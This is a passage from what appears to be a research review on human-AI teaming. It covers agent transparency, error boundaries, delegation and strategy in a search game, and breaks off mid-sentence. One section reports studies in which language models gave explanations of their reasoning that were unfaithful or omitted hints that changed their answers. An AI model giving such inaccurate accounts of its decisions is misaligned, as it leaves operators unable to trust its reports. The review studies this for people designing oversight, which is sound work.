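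Level 2 comes closest to decision information, but it explains individual decisions. A display might give "saving fuel" as the reason for one detour, whereas decision information would tell the operator when the agent takes detours in general. Srivastava, Lilly and Feigh call the first a local explanation and the second a global one in *Improving Human Situation Awareness in AI-Advised Decision Making*. An operator who sees enough local explanations may work out the global one, but the experiments on the transparency model were not designed to measure that.

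One experiment in the review used a simulated robot that carried supplies for an infantry squad. Participants watched a virtual environment for threats while monitoring the robot, and each used four versions of its display. The first version showed level 1 information, such as the robot's location, goal and resources. The second added the main reason for its current action, such as saving time. The third added projections, such as when the robot would arrive and what resources it would use up, and the fourth also showed uncertainty.

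People predicted the robot's future state better with the third display than with either of the first two. They also understood its reasoning better with the third than with the second, although the difference between displays accounted for only about 6 per cent of the variation in their answers. The review reports no gain from adding the motive alone, and none from adding uncertainty. So there is no evidence here that reasoning added anything to plans, and the benefit came with the projections. This result calls for caution for two reasons. The first display already indicated the strongest influence on the robot's reasoning, which left the second with little to add. And a person who has just read the robot's projected arrival time needs little understanding to answer a question about its future.

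Reasons look more useful in *Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human–Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management* (Mercado, Rupp and colleagues, 2016). Participants commanded a mixed group of unmanned vehicles and could accept or reject plans proposed by an agent. The agent showed the basic plan alone, the plan with its reasoning, or the plan with its reasoning, projections and uncertainty. According to the 2018 review, the more the agent showed, the better people were at accepting good plans and rejecting bad ones, and they took no longer to decide. In a later replication, the fullest display again produced the best decisions, but people took longer to reach them.

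The results may differ because the planning agent gave advice while the robot acted. Someone judging a proposed plan can compare the agent's reasons with their own knowledge and spot a constraint that no longer applies. When people keep track of a robot, they mainly want to know what it will do, which a projection shows directly.

Even when an AI gives advice, showing more of its reasoning isn't always better. Julia Wright and colleagues had participants guide a convoy of robotic vehicles while an agent called RoboLeader recommended route changes. In the first of two experiments, participants had information only about their original route. A short reason, such as "dense fog ahead", improved their choices and made them less likely to accept recommendations uncritically. When the message also gave the age of the report ("dense fog ahead, 1 hour"), both benefits disappeared. People may not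 have known how to interpret an hour-old report. In the second experiment, participants had information about both routes, and the reasons seemed to harm people prone to complacency more than they helped anyone. A reason helps most when it gives the operator a fact they lack and can interpret immediately.

*Situation Awareness-Based Agent Transparency For Human-Autonomy Teaming Effectiveness* (Chen, Barnes and colleagues, 2017) reports that operators' performance consistently improved as agents became more transparent. That summary drew on the supply robot and the planning agent, and the convoy experiments are an exception to it. In the robot and planner studies, each display also kept everything from the one before, so nobody saw plans and projections without the reasoning. A designer would need to test that display before concluding that operators need the reasoning at all.

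Agbeyibor, Bowers, Kolb and Feigh have since applied the model to a surveillance mission with several agents, in a paper in AIAA's conference volume *Human-Machine Teaming* (2026). The paper looks at team fluency. *Human-AI Collaboration Aboard Crewed Autonomous Intelligence, Surveillance, and Reconnaissance Aircraft* (Agbeyibor, 2024) defines team fluency through trust, workload, situation awareness and interaction, separately from mission performance.

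### Knowing the task instead

An operator can sometimes predict what an AI will do without knowing anything about how it decides. A competent AI will usually do the sensible thing, so an operator who can tell what is sensible in a situation can expect the AI to do it. If this works well, operators might be better off spending their time on the task than on the AI's rules.

The experiment by Srivastava and colleagues is the best evidence for this view, though it shows less than its abstract suggests. Ninety people, recruited online, decided whether to land a probe on Mars. They gave an initial decision, saw an AI's decision, and then made a final one with no time limit. Two-thirds first saw information about navigation satellites, dust storms and the craft's angle of entry, and half of these also answered questions about it. The other third saw only the proposed flight path. Nobody received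 an explanation of how the AI worked.

Before seeing the AI's verdict, people with the background information gave the same answer as the AI about 80 to 95 per cent of the time, compared with 60 to 85 per cent for those without it (p = 0.0001). Because the AI was always right, this means the information clearly improved people's own judgement. But after seeing the verdict, all the groups agreed with the AI about 90 per cent of the time (p = 0.93). Although the abstract reports better overall performance, the data better support the paper's conclusion, which says that the team's final performance did not improve significantly.

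According to the abstract, people also understood the AI better, but the evidence is that they agreed with it more often. Someone who understood Martian dust storms could do that without understanding the AI. The claim about over-reliance has a similar weakness. People without the background information changed their answers to match the AI's more often, which would be dangerous if the AI made mistakes, but in this experiment switching always gave them the right answer.

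Information about the task is therefore a serious alternative to information about the AI, but Srivastava and colleagues did not compare the two. Knowing the task lets an operator predict what a competent agent will do in an ordinary situation. But if the agent has a blind spot or an odd habit, such as flying to a site the pilot is about to reach, an operator who expects the sensible move will predict wrongly. Information about how the AI decides is most valuable where its choices differ from a sensible person's, so a short briefing could leave out the obvious rules and concentrate on the strange ones.

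Understanding how an AI works can also make people less watchful. In *From Use to Oversight*, an experiment with 48 users of AI writing assistants, people who had learned how the system works understood it better but let more of its errors through. An explanation of how a system produces sentences may make it seem orderly and competent, but people still have to read the sentences to catch the bad ones. The people who declared the control panel dead without pressing the button similarly trusted their understanding when a quick check would have corrected them. The experiment was small, and a writing assistant is not a teammate that acts on its own, but the result is a reason not to use a comprehension test to decide who is ready to supervise an AI.

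### The handler's argument

Some philosophers doubt that operators need to know how an AI decides. *AI, Trust, and Teaming* (Wood, 2026) argues that people who work with an opaque AI, especially in war, should think of themselves as handlers rather than users. A dog handler cannot inspect the dog's reasoning and does not need to. With long experience, the handler gets a sense of what the dog will do and when it is likely to misbehave, and takes responsibility for letting it off the leash. Wood thinks people can work with AI systems in the same way, and that familiarity matters more than transparency. People trust one another without being able to inspect each other's reasoning, and pilots and tank commanders often sense that something is wrong with a machine before they can say what.

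Wood doesn't test the argument with an experiment, but some results already described bear on it. In the search game, practice improved people's quiz scores as much as reading did. On the control panel, people without a diagram needed about eight actions per fault by their third run through the faults, a level the diagram group reached by its second. Familiarity can evidently replace explanation to a considerable extent.

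It was a slow replacement, though. On their first run, the people without the diagram tried 23 actions per fault, compared with 9 for the others, and by the end of the session three of the five had not reached the experimenters' standard for steady performance. A wrong action on a laboratory panel wastes a few seconds, but with an armed aircraft the consequences may be far worse, which is presumably why Wood wants handlers to gain their experience during the AI's training and not in the field.

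Familiarity also generalizes poorly to new situations. A pilot who has watched an agent choose the nearest site a hundred times may conclude that it always does so, and be surprised the first time it goes to a large group elsewhere on the map, which a pilot who knew the rule would expect. People who had practised in the search game were also weakest on target selection. Wood accepts that a handler cannot be sure how an AI will behave in a new environment and treats this as a reason for caution, but it is also a reason to tell the handler the rule, if there is one.

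The comparison with dogs fails in other ways, several of which Wood acknowledges. Dogs make mistakes out of fear or frenzy, and handlers can learn to anticipate these mistakes. An AI may fail because of a programming error, corrupted training data or enemy interference, and may give no outward sign beforehand. One fault can also affect many machines at once. A software update can change an agent's behavior overnight, so that its handler's sense of how it behaves is no longer accurate.

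Wood concedes that trust based on familiarity does not automatically bring accurate prediction, and that some technical knowledge is necessary. Wood's handlers would also see the data their AI trained on and the mistakes it made, learn how its developers corrected those mistakes, and try to trick or break it themselves. Someone who had done all this would know the AI's priorities and many of its rules, even if nobody had written them down. On this reading, the argument is a good reason not to teach operators the internal mechanism. It gives much less reason to withhold a rule that the designers could state in a sentence, because a handler who starts with the rule can use the practice time to learn where it fails.

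### When the teammate is a language model

The agent in the search game followed a rule that could be written down, but an agent built on a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, usually does not. Its developers can give it instructions in plain English, such as to deal with weapons first, and an operator can read them. But an operator can learn how the agent weighs those instructions when they conflict only by watching what it does. Beyond the agent's goals and priorities, there may be no short and accurate description of how it decides, because its decisions are computed from billions of numbers that nobody can read as a rule.

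A language model can answer questions about itself, but the accuracy of its answers seems to depend on the kind of information requested. In *Self-Interpretability* (2025), Plunkett, Morris and colleagues trained two OpenAI models to choose between options such as apartments or loans according to randomly generated preferences. A model might learn to give natural light a lot of weight and quiet very little, without ever seeing those weights stated. Asked afterwards how much weight they gave each attribute, which this report calls their priorities, the models answered with fair accuracy, and further training made them more accurate.

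An AI model's explanation of how it reached an answer may not be reliable. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) traced how one of the company's Claude models added 36 and 59. One set of internal pathways estimated the size of the answer while another worked out its last digit. When asked how it got the answer, the model instead described the method children learn at school, adding the units and carrying the one, which gives the right sum but was not the method it had used.

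An inaccurate account of how a model did arithmetic would do an operator little harm, but an account that leaves out something that changed the model's decision matters more. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues, also at Anthropic, added hints about the answer to test questions and picked out the cases where a hint had changed a model's response. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its written reasoning in only 25 per cent of these cases, and DeepSeek's R1 in 39 per cent. An operator who relied on that reasoning to learn what influenced the model would have missed the hint in most of these cases.

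Newer models have replaced all of those in these studies, so the percentages may not describe the agents people work with now. The difference between grades is likely to last longer, because a plausible account of a decision is easy to produce whether or not it is true. Plunkett and colleagues could check the models' answers only because they had set the preferences themselves, and an operator has no known preferences to check against.

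A useful description of these agents would have to come mostly from testing. Developers could run an agent through many versions of the situations its operators will face and report what it did. To use invented figures, they might report that it went to the nearest site in 43 of 50 runs and that most of the exceptions involved a nearby weapon. This description would be less tidy than a rule, and developers would have to repeat the tests after every update, but it would not depend on the model's account of itself. The agent's own statements are safest to rely on when they concern its next move. If it says it is heading for the northern group, the pilot can see within seconds whether it has turned north, but its stated reason for going there might be wrong for months without anyone noticing.

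## Does it help to know where the AI is better or worse than the person?

Tests that record an agent's behavior can also measure how well it performs, and an operator can use those measurements without understanding the agent's decisions. Telling people which cases an AI handles badly has improved results in some experiments, mostly by modest amounts. But to divide work well, people also have to judge their own ability, and many do that poorly.

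### What the knowledge is worth

An AI's error boundary is the line between the cases it gets right and the cases it gets wrong. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *Beyond Accuracy*, define it formally. For each input x, such as a patient's record, the AI produces an output h(x), such as a recommendation to enrol the patient in a costly outpatient programme. The error boundary is a function f that takes both and returns "true" if the output is right and "false" if it is wrong:

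f(x, h(x)) → {true, false}

The person's mental model of the boundary is also a function, m, which returns "true" for the cases where they expect the AI to be right:

m(x′) → {true, false}

x′ stands for the features the person can see, which may differ from those the AI uses. A doctor may know that a patient skips their medication when that isn't in the electronic record. The AI may detect trends in test results that the doctor has missed. Wherever m and f disagree, the person accepts a wrong answer or rejects a right one.

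Bansal and colleagues built a game in which such mistakes cost money. Participants inspected objects on an assembly line for defects with the help of an AI called Marvin. For each object, they could accept Marvin's answer or press a button that computed the correct one. Accepting a right answer earned 4 cents, accepting a wrong one lost 16 cents, and pressing the button earned nothing. If Marvin is right with probability p, accepting its answer earns on average

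4p − 16(1 − p) = 20p − 16 cents,

which is more than zero only if p is above 0.8. The table applies this formula to an AI that is right 80 per cent of the time overall. The two splits by type of case are invented.

| What the person knows | Best policy | Average earnings per round |
|---|---|---|
| Only that the AI is right 80% of the time | Accepting everything is no better than accepting nothing | 0 cents |
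| It is right 85% of the time on half the cases and 75% on the rest | Accept on the better half | 0.5 cents |
| It is right 95% of the time on half the cases and 65% on the rest | Accept on the better half | 1.5 cents |
| Exactly which cases it gets wrong | Accept on all the others | 3.2 cents |

The AI is equally accurate in every row, so the difference in earnings comes entirely from what the person knows. Even rough knowledge raises earnings, provided it moves the person's estimate of the AI's accuracy across the 80 per cent threshold in some cases. If an AI is right 99 per cent of the time on half the cases and 91 per cent on the rest, a person playing this game should accept its answer every time, whether or not they know which half a case belongs to.

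Knowing where the AI fails also becomes less valuable as the AI improves, unless its mistakes are very costly. Accepting every answer from an AI that is right 95 per cent of the time earns 3 cents a round, so knowing exactly where it fails adds only 0.8 cents. But if each mistake cost ten times as much, accepting every answer would lose money, and the same knowledge would be worth 3.8 cents. An operator may still need to know where an AI teammate fails, even if it seldom does, when one failure could destroy an aircraft.

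### Patterns people can and cannot learn

Nobody told the participants where Marvin failed, so they had to work it out from what they won and lost. Marvin's mistakes depended on visible features such as colour, shape and size. In one version, it was wrong about every small circle. One participant lost money on a small red circle and began overriding Marvin on those, then lost money on small blue circles and was slow to understand why. The participant learned to override Marvin on blue ones too, made another mistake on a red one, and only then treated all small circles alike. Most of this participant's mistakes came before round 45.

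Simple patterns were easier to learn. Participants scored higher when Marvin failed on one combination of features, such as red squares, than when it failed on two, such as red squares and small circles. Scores were generally lower when the objects had more features, because there were more possible patterns to rule out.

Participants also did better when Marvin's failures were more consistent. When it failed on 70 or 85 per cent of the objects that fitted the pattern and never on any others, more and more participants made the right choice as the game went on. When it failed on 85 per cent of the objects that fitted the pattern and 15 per cent of the rest, the share who chose correctly stayed at only about half. Someone who knew the pattern would have been right at least 85 per cent of the time.

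The payoffs may be part of the reason, since the noisier pattern also gave participants less to gain by learning it. When Marvin made errors on both sides of the boundary, it was right on 85 per cent of the objects outside the pattern, so accepting its answers there earned an average of 1 cent. Without those stray errors, accepting its answers there earned 4 cents.

The experiment probably makes this kind of learning look easier than it is. Bansal and colleagues hired 25 people for each condition and dropped the lowest-scoring quarter to remove careless participants, which may also have removed people who tried to find the pattern and failed. Marvin's errors were also much more regular than those of most real systems. Seven years later, *Navigating AI Errors* (2026), in the proceedings of the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society, notes that little research has yet compared patterns of AI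 errors.

The kind of error matters as well as the kind of case, which is why the formal definition includes the AI's output. A collision warning for a drone can miss a real threat or sound a false alarm. If it never misses a threat but often sounds false alarms, the operator can relax while it is silent but should check each warning. If it misses threats but never sounds a false alarm, the operator can trust every warning but should keep watching for threats while it is silent. Jackson, Sato and colleagues (2026) note in *Automation Error Bias, Trust, and Dependence Behaviors* that earlier research found misses and false alarms to have different effects on how people depend on automation. It was unclear whether this was because one kind of error is easier to notice or because of how the errors affect trust.

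Experience with human colleagues can mislead an operator about where an AI will fail. Schneier on Security's *AI Mistakes Are Very Different from Human Mistakes* points out that people's mistakes cluster at the edges of their knowledge and often come with an admission of ignorance. Someone who gets one calculus problem wrong will probably get others wrong, and may well say they don't know calculus. The mistakes of current AI models, particularly language models, don't follow this pattern.

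Researchers call this uneven pattern of ability a jagged frontier. *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026) tested whether it makes people less willing to use an AI tool. The researchers showed 577 American adults ten attempts by an AI tool to draw a diagram from a written prompt. The tool failed on one, three or five of them, and the failures were on either the simplest or the most complex diagrams. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool themselves, with a reward of 50 cents for each successful diagram. The average bid fell from 27 cents after one failure to 24 after three and 21 after five. Failures on easy diagrams did not lower bids significantly more than failures on hard ones, contrary to the researchers' prediction.

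Anthis and colleagues suggest that people may tolerate an odd pattern of errors if they can see it clearly. People readily use a calculator for sums, for example, because they know it is superhuman at arithmetic and useless at conversation. If they are right, an AI teammate can fail in different places than a person would, as long as its operator knows where it fails. Their experiment didn't test this idea, because it varied how surprising the errors were and not how easy they were to learn.

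The bids also moved less than the evidence seems to justify. When the tool's success rate drops from 90 to 50 per cent, each attempt is worth 20 cents less, yet the average bid fell by only 6 cents. Participants wrote their own prompts, so some may have expected to do better or worse than the examples. But *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) measured beliefs directly and found similar caution. The 240 participants used one simulated AI to check grammar, plan travel and answer questions about images, and its accuracy differed by task. As participants saw more of the AI's answers, their estimates of its accuracy moved in the right direction, but only about half as far as they should have under probability theory.

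They also carried their estimates of the AI's accuracy from one task to the next. For every 10 points higher they rated it at the end of one task, they rated it 3 to 4 points higher at the start of the next. An operator who does this with an agent that classifies sites well may expect too much of it when it has to avoid weapons. Giving operators a separate accuracy figure for each type of work could correct that expectation before they act on it.

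### Telling people where the AI fails

Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023), in *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior*, tested whether it helps to tell people where an AI does badly. They recruited 225 people and excluded 16, most for failing an attention check. Participants had to spot fake hotel reviews, classify satellite images or identify birds. A third worked alone, a third saw an AI's answers, and a third saw the answers and, whenever a case belonged to a type the AI handled badly, a short description of that weakness. A description might give the AI's accuracy for that type or name two classes it often confused.

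Each person judged 30 cases. The AI's answers were scripted to be right on 19 of 20 ordinary cases, but on only two of five in one weak group and one of five in another. Among the reviews, the weak groups were those with fewer than 50 words and those with more than three exclamation marks.

On the reviews and the birds, people who saw the AI's answers with descriptions were significantly more accurate than people working alone, while people who saw only the answers were not. Having the AI and its descriptions plausibly raised accuracy by 6 to 22 percentage points for reviews and by just above zero to 16 for birds. On the birds, people and AI together also did better than either did alone. But people with descriptions were not significantly more accurate overall than people who saw only the AI's answers in any of the three tasks. The evidence that the descriptions themselves helped is therefore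 weaker than the evidence that the AI's answers and the descriptions helped together.

Bird identification is the best example of descriptions working as intended. The AI often confused red-bellied and red-headed woodpeckers, which people could tell apart fairly well on their own. People who saw the AI's answers without a description did worse on these birds than people with no AI. Adding a description removed most of that harm by warning people to look for themselves.

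With the reviews, the descriptions did not improve accuracy on either weak group, and the gain came mainly from ordinary reviews, where people relied more on the AI. Cabrera and colleagues think participants didn't know what to do with a warning about a review they couldn't judge themselves. They could have reversed the AI's answer. A review is either truthful or fake, so when the AI is right about only one in five reviews of some type, the opposite answer is right four times in five. Participants apparently responded to the low figure by relying on their own judgement, which was little better than chance for fake reviews. Telling them to reverse the AI's answer might have helped them more than giving them the accuracy figure.

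Descriptions did not help with the satellite images, where people working alone were already about 90 per cent accurate. If they were equally accurate on every type of image, even a perfect division of the work, with the AI taking the 20 ordinary images and the person the other ten, would have raised accuracy only to about 93 per cent. *Three Challenges for AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Steyvers and Kumar, 2024) gives two reasons why a person and an AI together may not outperform the better of the two. The person may rely on the AI at the wrong times, or there may be nothing to gain, because one is far more accurate than the other or both fail on the same cases. Information about the AI can fix only the first problem.

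The study's design probably exaggerated the benefit of the descriptions. Cabrera and colleagues told everyone who had the AI that it was 90 per cent accurate, although it was right in only 22 of the 30 cases, or 73 per cent. They argue that this affected both groups equally. But the descriptions corrected the false impression for only one group, so some of their benefit may have come from undoing a misleading claim.

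Behzad, Gurney and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem in *Beyond Predictions* by telling participants the AI's true overall accuracy. They asked 272 people to judge from a short profile whether someone earned more than $80,000 a year. The AI was right in 80 per cent of the cases. Participants learned after each judgement whether they had been right, and after ten practice cases they judged 40 more for a bonus.

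| What participants saw | Average score | Correct out of 40 |
|---|---|---|
| The profile only | 78.0% | 31.2 |
| The AI's prediction as well | 79.0% | 31.6 |
| The prediction and the AI's overall accuracy | 79.6% | 31.8 |
| The prediction and the AI's confidence in it | 82.5% | 33.0 |
| The prediction, overall accuracy and accuracy on similar people | 81.5% | 32.6 |

Only the last two groups did significantly better than people without the AI. This fits the payoff example, where overall accuracy gave people no reason to treat one case differently from another. With information specific to the case, people got one or two more answers right out of 40. Those two groups also scored slightly above the AI's 80 per cent, though Behzad and colleagues did not test whether that difference could be due to chance.

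Behzad and colleagues recruited the people who worked alone separately and did not assign them at random, which weakens the comparison with that group. In any case, a designer would want to know what the extra information adds when people already see the AI's predictions. Showing confidence added 3.5 percentage points, and showing accuracy on similar people added 2.5. By a rough calculation from the published spread of scores, the first gain is barely large enough for a study this size to detect, and the second is too small.

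Behzad and colleagues estimated the AI's accuracy on similar people by training a second, simpler program to group profiles by how often the AI got them right. This automated estimate of the error boundary was rough. When half of the test cases were AI errors, the program could tell the errors from the successes only 66 per cent of the time.

The researchers chose the cases so that half of the AI's errors came with a suitably low figure and half with a misleadingly high one. When the figure was low, the odds of following the error were about 40 per cent lower with confidence and 45 per cent lower with accuracy on similar people, compared with seeing only predictions. When the figure was high, the odds were 2.8 times as high with confidence and 1.9 times as high with accuracy on similar people. The difference between the two kinds of figure was not significant, so these results are not enough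 reason to prefer one.

People evidently used the figures whether or not the figures were right. An outdated error boundary, perhaps one that predates an update that changed where the AI fails, could therefore do more harm than no information. Figures also help less the more often they mislead. Behzad and colleagues fixed how often their figures misled by design, so their gain of one or two answers is weak evidence of what a better or worse estimate would achieve.

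Cabrera and colleagues found that the information made no significant difference to how helpful or trustworthy people considered the AI, and Behzad and colleagues found no significant difference in how well people thought they understood it. A team that relied only on a satisfaction survey would have concluded that the information had no effect.

### Judging oneself

The button in the assembly-line game always gave the right answer, so participants only had to know where Marvin failed. Usually the alternative to an AI's answer is the person's own, which may also be wrong. With the same payoffs, a person who was right with probability q would earn 20q − 16 cents on average by answering alone. Accepting the AI's answer would be better only if p, the probability that the AI was right, was greater than q. So misjudging q can lead to the wrong choice just as easily as misjudging p.

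In the earlier example of 100 sites, the pilot did best by giving the AI the coastal ones. A pilot who knew the AI's record perfectly but wrongly believed they never missed a coastal site themselves would keep all 100 and get 80 right instead of 90.

Fügener, Grahl and colleagues (2022), in *Cognitive Challenges in Human–Artificial Intelligence Collaboration*, studied how well people judge when to hand a task to an AI. Participants sorted photographs of animals and everyday objects into classes. In one condition they could hand any photograph to an image-recognition AI, and in another the AI could hand photographs to them. When the AI delegated, the pair outperformed the AI working alone, even if the person was not very good at the task. There was no such gain when people delegated.

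People were willing to use the AI. In a working-paper version, *Cognitive challenges in human-AI collaboration* (Fügener, Grahl and colleagues, 2019), the researchers taught participants a good rule, which was to handle a photograph themselves if they were certain of the answer and delegate it if they weren't. This rule requires no knowledge of the AI, because handing over a photograph that one would have got wrong can't lower the score, however bad the AI is. Participants followed the rule consistently, but their results improved only slightly, because they were poor judges of which photographs they would get right. Fügener and colleagues use the term metaknowledge for the ability to judge this.

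The AI had an advantage here because it gave each possible class a score that roughly indicated how likely that class was to be correct. This helps explain why it could benefit from weak partners. Suppose the AI hands a person the 20 photographs it is least confident about, and would have got eight of them right. A person who gets only 10 of the 20 right still adds two correct answers.

Steyvers and Kumar review more encouraging evidence about people's judgement. In one experiment, participants made many decisions about whether to rely on an AI. They took account of their own confidence, the AI's confidence and its overall performance, and came close to the best possible strategy. Steyvers and Kumar suggest that people develop a better sense of an AI's relative ability when they see the consequences of relying on it. Someone who only watches the AI make mistakes may think less of it without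 realising that they would have made just as many.

Fügener and colleagues gave no feedback in their main experiments, and participants had to delegate without seeing the AI's answer. Either difference could explain the contrasting results. Operators of an AI teammate may be closer to this situation, because they have to assign a job before the agent has done it and may not find out until much later whether they would have done it better themselves.

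More recent studies give further reasons to doubt that people are good at comparing an AI's abilities with their own. In Biswas and colleagues' experiment, people's decisions to delegate depended mainly on how accurate they thought the AI was. The paper is inconsistent about whether their confidence in themselves also mattered. According to the abstract, it had a separate effect, but according to the introduction, it did not predict delegation once beliefs about the AI were taken into account. Either way, people gave more weight to their beliefs about the AI than to their confidence in themselves.

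*The efficiency-gain illusion* (2026) found that people used AI on simple tasks more often than people predict, and overestimated how much it helped. Participants who worked without it did not take significantly longer and reported less mental effort. *SCAN* (2026), a framework for dividing tasks between people and generative AI, cites research in which people who relied more on AI became worse at detecting its errors without becoming less confident. If the same happens with agents, operators could become less accurate at judging an agent's strengths relative to their own the longer they work with it.

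An organisation could avoid much of the problem by measuring the operator as well as the AI. A pilot who reads "On coastal sites, you have been right 76 per cent of the time and the AI 96 per cent" doesn't have to guess their own ability. Neither Cabrera and colleagues nor Behzad and colleagues gave participants this pair of figures for each type of case. One group in Behzad and colleagues' experiment came closest, knowing the AI's overall accuracy and their own practice score, but these two totals brought no significant gain. The payoff example suggests that a breakdown by type of case should help, but this remains to be tested. The breakdown would also require many recorded cases for each operator, since ten practice trials can't reliably distinguish someone who is right 76 per cent of the time from someone who is right 90 per cent.

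### From single answers to shared work

Nearly all of these experiments asked people to accept or reject an answer. Other limits of such research, according to Steyvers and Kumar, are that many studies use simulated AIs with preset accuracy, the stakes are usually low, and most studies last a single session. The delegation experiments come closest to working with an agent because either the person or the AI does the whole job, but sorting one photograph doesn't affect the next.

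As the search game suggested, relative strengths may be hard to discover when two teammates act in the same task. Someone who receives advice can compare the AI's answer with their own on the same case and see which was right. But when a pilot sends an agent to a site, only the agent goes there, so the pilot has no result of their own to compare. If the pilot gives the agent the hardest sites, it may look worse than it is.

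The definition of an error boundary also doesn't fully fit joint action, because it sorts outputs into right and wrong, while an agent's most useful strength may be speed, range or, as in the search game, an aircraft that withstands more damage. The pilot also can't simply give each job to whoever is better at it, because an aircraft can be in only one place at a time, whereas an adviser can easily answer every question. Even if the agent is better at everything, the pilot still has to decide which jobs most need it and do some of the others.

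## How does a fact about the AI become a team strategy?

Knowing which teammate is better at a job doesn't settle how much of it each should do. In the search game, pilots who learned that the agent's aircraft was tougher sensibly sent it after weapons. But many left it all the weapons, which was more than it could finish in time, and so missed the largest bonus.

### From a fact to an order

A fact about the agent can affect the team's results only if the pilot gets through several steps, and each can go wrong.

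| Step | Example | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Learn | The agent's aircraft withstands more damage than mine | The pilot never finds out, or can't yet apply it |
| Predict or compare | It will survive weapons that would cripple me | The pilot remembers the rule but not its limits |
| Divide the work | It identifies weapons and I classify sites | The pilot gives it more than it can finish |
| Give orders | Search for weapons in the north-west | The controls don't offer the order the pilot has in mind |
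| Watch | How many weapons are left, and how much time? | The pilot is busy flying |
| Revise | I'll take the last few weapons myself | The pilot has no evidence that another plan would do better |

In Bowers and colleagues' experiment, more than half of each group failed to predict the agent's behaviour in the third quiz question. When the agent set its own priorities, it favoured the quarter of the map with the most unclassified sites only if that quarter had at least seven more than the next. The question asked about a quarter with six more, so anyone who remembered only that the agent prefers crowded areas would have got it wrong. During play, a pilot who made this mistake might have left a crowded quarter to an agent that was not going there.

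Orders could go wrong even when the prediction was right. Bowers and colleagues gave the agent one setting for sites alone and another for sites and weapons together, but none for weapons alone. A pilot who planned to classify every site and leave only the weapons to the agent could not give that order. The agent flew to whatever was nearest, so it could spend time on sites the pilot was about to reach. Waypoints allowed more precision, but they switched off the agent's route planning, so the pilot had to plan the route. Area settings covered either a quarter of the map or all of it, so a pilot who wanted the agent to search one half had to change the order partway through. In Auto, the agent decided whether to look for weapons based on its own damage and the number of hostile sites nearby, so that setting did not solve the problem either. Pilots therefore needed to know which orders the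 agent could carry out as well as what it was good at.

### The arithmetic of playing safe

A team earned 10 points for each site it classified and 5 for each weapon it identified. At the end of a round, it earned 70 points for each of the pilot's ten health points that remained and 15 for each second left on the clock. Losing the pilot's aircraft reduced the score by 400 points, and losing the agent's reduced it by 300.

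Pilots who gave the agent all the dangerous work typically scored about 1,300 points, 600 for classifying the sites and 700 for keeping full health. They earned no time bonus, because the clock stopped early only when the team had identified every weapon, and the agent could not do that alone in four minutes. The largest time bonus anyone earned was 1,260 points, for finishing 84 seconds early, which was nearly as much as those pilots' typical total.

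Losing one health point lowers the team's score by 70 points, as much as finishing 70 ÷ 15, or about 4.7, seconds later. If a pilot helps with the weapons and loses four health points, the team loses 280 points and has to finish at least 19 seconds earlier to make up for them. The last three rows below are invented, and the totals leave out the few points for weapons.

| What the pilot does | Sites | Health | Time | Total |
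|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves all weapons to the agent | 600 | 700 | 0 | 1,300 |
| Helps, loses 4 health points, finishes 40 seconds early | 600 | 420 | 600 | 1,620 |
| Helps, loses 4 health points, finishes 10 seconds early | 600 | 420 | 150 | 1,170 |
| Helps, loses 4 health points, does not finish | 600 | 420 | 0 | 1,020 |

If the only possible outcomes were finishing 40 seconds early and not finishing at all, helping would raise the score on average when the chance of finishing was above 280 ÷ 600, or 47 per cent. Helping without finishing is the worst choice, because a weapon by itself is worth only a fourteenth of a health point. A pilot who takes damage to identify all but one of the weapons loses health points and gets no bonus for finishing early. Losing the aircraft takes away at least 1,100 points (700 for health and the 400-point penalty), as much as finishing 73 seconds early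 would earn. Many participants who took the risk lost more from damage than they gained from the time they saved, although the best players earned both bonuses.

The safe strategy's 1,300 points were slightly above the average score of every group in the experiment, including those that took more risks. Bowers and colleagues nevertheless describe readers of the document as over-fixated on this strategy, because it kept many of them from scoring higher. Whether that matters depends on the pilot's goal. The top fifth of participants received a 25 per cent bonus, which favoured those willing to accept more variable scores. A commander who could not replace a lost aircraft would probably prefer the safe strategy.

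Still, the readers' reasoning had a gap. The agent's tougher aircraft is a reason to give it more of the dangerous work than the pilot, but not a reason to give it everything. Whether it can take everything depends on how much it can do in four minutes. If there were 20 weapons and the agent could reach 15, the pilot would have to take the other five, preferably the easiest to approach. A sentence about the agent's capacity would have been as useful to these pilots as the one about its strength.

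The safe strategy also gave pilots little reason to reconsider. A pilot who never approaches a weapon never learns how much damage it would do or how much time it would save, and a steady score of 1,300 looks like success. It is plausible that readers over-committed to their plan, but the experiment did not measure this directly, since nobody asked them after each round whether they had considered another. Their average was also the highest of the three groups in the final round, which would be surprising if they were stuck.

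### In what sense is the strategy shared?

A pilot might say "we split the map", but only the pilot knows there is a plan. The agent has one setting for what to look for and another for where to look. It has no model of the pilot, so it cannot detect that the pilot has fallen behind in the other half, or that the split was meant to cover the whole map. A human wingman who understood that purpose might come over to help. With the rule-based agent, the strategy is shared only in the sense that the two aircraft's actions complement each other, and the pilot alone has to notice when they no longer do.

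Giving the agent a model of the person does not automatically help the team. In *Facilitating Human-AI Coordination through Computational Theory of Mind* (Seow, Heidari and Gonzalez, 2025), people played a medic or a firefighter in a burning building, with an AI in the other role. Each chose one of two rooms to search without knowing the other's choice. Sometimes the team saved more victims by entering the same room, where the firefighter could suppress the fire for the medic, and sometimes by splitting up. One agent learned only from its own choices and their results. Another also predicted which room the person would choose and picked the best room given that prediction.

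In simulations, pairing the predicting agent with the simpler one worked well. With 194 human participants, the predicting agent had no advantage over the simpler one. On a scale from 0 (the worst possible result) to 100 (the best), teams averaged 64 with the predicting agent and 65 with the simpler one, compared with 54 for an agent that chose at random and 86 for an ideal partner. There was room to improve, but the agent's model of the person was right at most 65 per cent of the time, when chance would give 50 per cent. Fitting the model to each participant's choices afterwards raised its accuracy to about 80 per cent. Seow and colleagues also hid the agent's choices from participants, who therefore could not adapt to it.

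The results were better in *Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* (2025), in which researchers at Carnegie Mellon and three other universities built an agent for a timed version of Overcooked, a game where two cooks share a kitchen. They sorted recordings of other AI agents' play into styles and trained the new agent to respond to each. During a game, every style yields a prediction of the partner's next action. If a style gave probability p to what the partner actually did, its weight w changes in two steps:

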